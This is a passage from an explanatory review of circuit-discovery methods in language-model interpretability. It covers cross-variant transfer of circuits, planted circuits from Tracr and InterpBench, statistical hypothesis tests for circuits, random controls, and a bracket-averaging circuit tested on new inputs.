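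Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also argue for different mechanisms, and they tested whether circuits work on one another's prompts. They first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. A single circuit found from a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in the circuits for both tasks, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness even when it combines two mechanisms.

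They then compared variants of a single task, such as active and passive sentences, in 136 pairs over three models.

| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both do | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores, then finding one circuit for each group.

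*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches the opposite conclusion about changes in vocabulary. Its task was to copy a word from an earlier sequence, using either rare or common words. Circuits for words of different frequency overlapped only slightly less than circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency, with overlap indices of 0.37 and 0.39 in the largest model (1.4 billion weights). Edges that seemed specific to one frequency helped almost as much on the others, and only 1 or 2 per cent of them reappeared when the search was repeated. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most frequencies recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. On this view, the computation is the same for all frequencies, and each search returns one of several interchangeable sets of edges that can carry it out.

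The same analysis detected a difference where one existed. Six small transformers were trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and ablation had already confirmed that the rules used different parts of the models. The circuits for the two rules differed both in their edges and in what they could do.

Much of the disagreement arises because studies change different things about the prompt. Swapping common words for rare ones leaves the structure of the problem intact, while rewording a sentence or asking about a later item can require different steps. Low overlap alone isn't enough to choose between the explanations, since in a large model even circuits from two searches on the same kind of prompt may share fewer than half their edges. Transfer is better evidence, but a failure in one direction isn't conclusive. In the word-copying task, rare-word circuits from the largest model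 were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but common-word circuits were only 72 per cent accurate on rare words, apparently because the rare-word circuits were larger. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are therefore the clearest evidence for separate mechanisms, while the 86 one-way failures are ambiguous.

The results of transfer tests also depend on which edges stay active. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit active, including edges the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

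### Planting a circuit

Researchers can know which circuit is the model's own if they build it in. The tool Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a set of small, partly artificial models that each implement a specified circuit. Researchers can check a search method or a score against these known circuits.

In Geng and colleagues' experiments on ten InterpBench tasks, behavioural scores sometimes ranked other circuits above the planted one. On one task, the planted circuit agreed with the model on 97.8 per cent of test prompts, while 30 different circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG averaged 100 per cent. On another, faithfulness scores under zero ablation were higher for an altered circuit than for the planted one in 72 per cent of comparisons, even though these higher-scoring altered circuits gave the model's answer 61 percentage points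 less often on average.

A method that works on planted circuits may still fail on natural ones, because compiled and partly artificial models are tidier than ordinary ones. Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 8.7 per cent of the pairs of circuits that search methods found in InterpBench models, and 18.0 per cent in ordinary language models. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differed. Still, there is little reason to trust a method on natural circuits if it fails on planted ones.

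### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Each test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the circuit is ideal.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. If Δ is the difference, an ideal circuit should come out ahead about half the time:

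$$\left| \Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

A circuit fails if it outperforms the model on 90 of 100 prompts. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores still depend statistically on the full model's. If they do, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. To set a standard for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing edges from those paths. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no greater effect.

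| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated text | fail | pass | pass |
| Name completion (IOI) | fail | fail | fail |
| Spans of years | fail | fail | fail |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |

The compiled circuits show that an ideal circuit can pass all three tests, but the best-studied natural circuit fails them all. Shi and colleagues still found the natural circuits far from random, and two of them could lose a fifth of their edges with little effect.

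Passing is weaker evidence than failing because the tests treat a circuit as ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a bad circuit may pass if there are too few prompts. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outperforms the full model and how often the reverse happens. Like average faithfulness, it can therefore miss opposite errors on different prompts.

Causal scrubbing, an older procedure that Gao and colleagues regard as the better standard, tests individual nodes more strictly. If two values of a node are equivalent under an explanation, swapping them should change nothing. Replacing any node outside the circuit with its value on any other input should also change nothing. The sparse models' circuits don't fully meet either condition. In early experiments, even the second condition was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation test.

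### Random controls and new inputs

Comparing a circuit with random sets of edges of the same size tests whether its score is due to size alone. This test is easy to pass in a large network. In the largest model that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied, circuits kept about 3 per cent of 80,581 edges, and edges chosen at random at that density will seldom form useful paths. Outscoring them is little evidence of whether another circuit would work equally well.

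A stricter control tests whether the optimisation used to find the circuit could succeed by chance. For RESCUE, Liu and colleagues optimised random masks before testing them. The nonsense task applies the real search to a rule the model never learned, and the networks whose weights Conmy and colleagues had reset served the same purpose. If the search also succeeds in these cases, its success on the real task is poor evidence that the model contains the circuit.

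Researchers can also use a circuit to predict how the model will behave on inputs they didn't use to find it. Gao and colleagues traced the circuit that determines whether one of the sparse models closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the threshold were 0.1, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2 and count as nested, but two among 50 would average 0.04, which is too low.

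An average like this should fail in two ways. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should make the model close the list twice, and a very long nested list should make it close only once. The model made both mistakes. The test on long lists ablated nothing, so its result doesn't depend on how the circuit behaves in isolation. That result is the best evidence that any of these circuits describes what the intact model does.

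Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which must fail through their own circuits. Any circuit that averaged brackets would make the same mistake, so the prediction is better evidence for the averaging step than for the particular nodes. To choose between two circuits, researchers need inputs that produce different outputs from each. Sentences with two women's names produced different outputs from the circuits for choosing between "him" and "her", and the model's own answers ruled out the circuit that relied on the second name.
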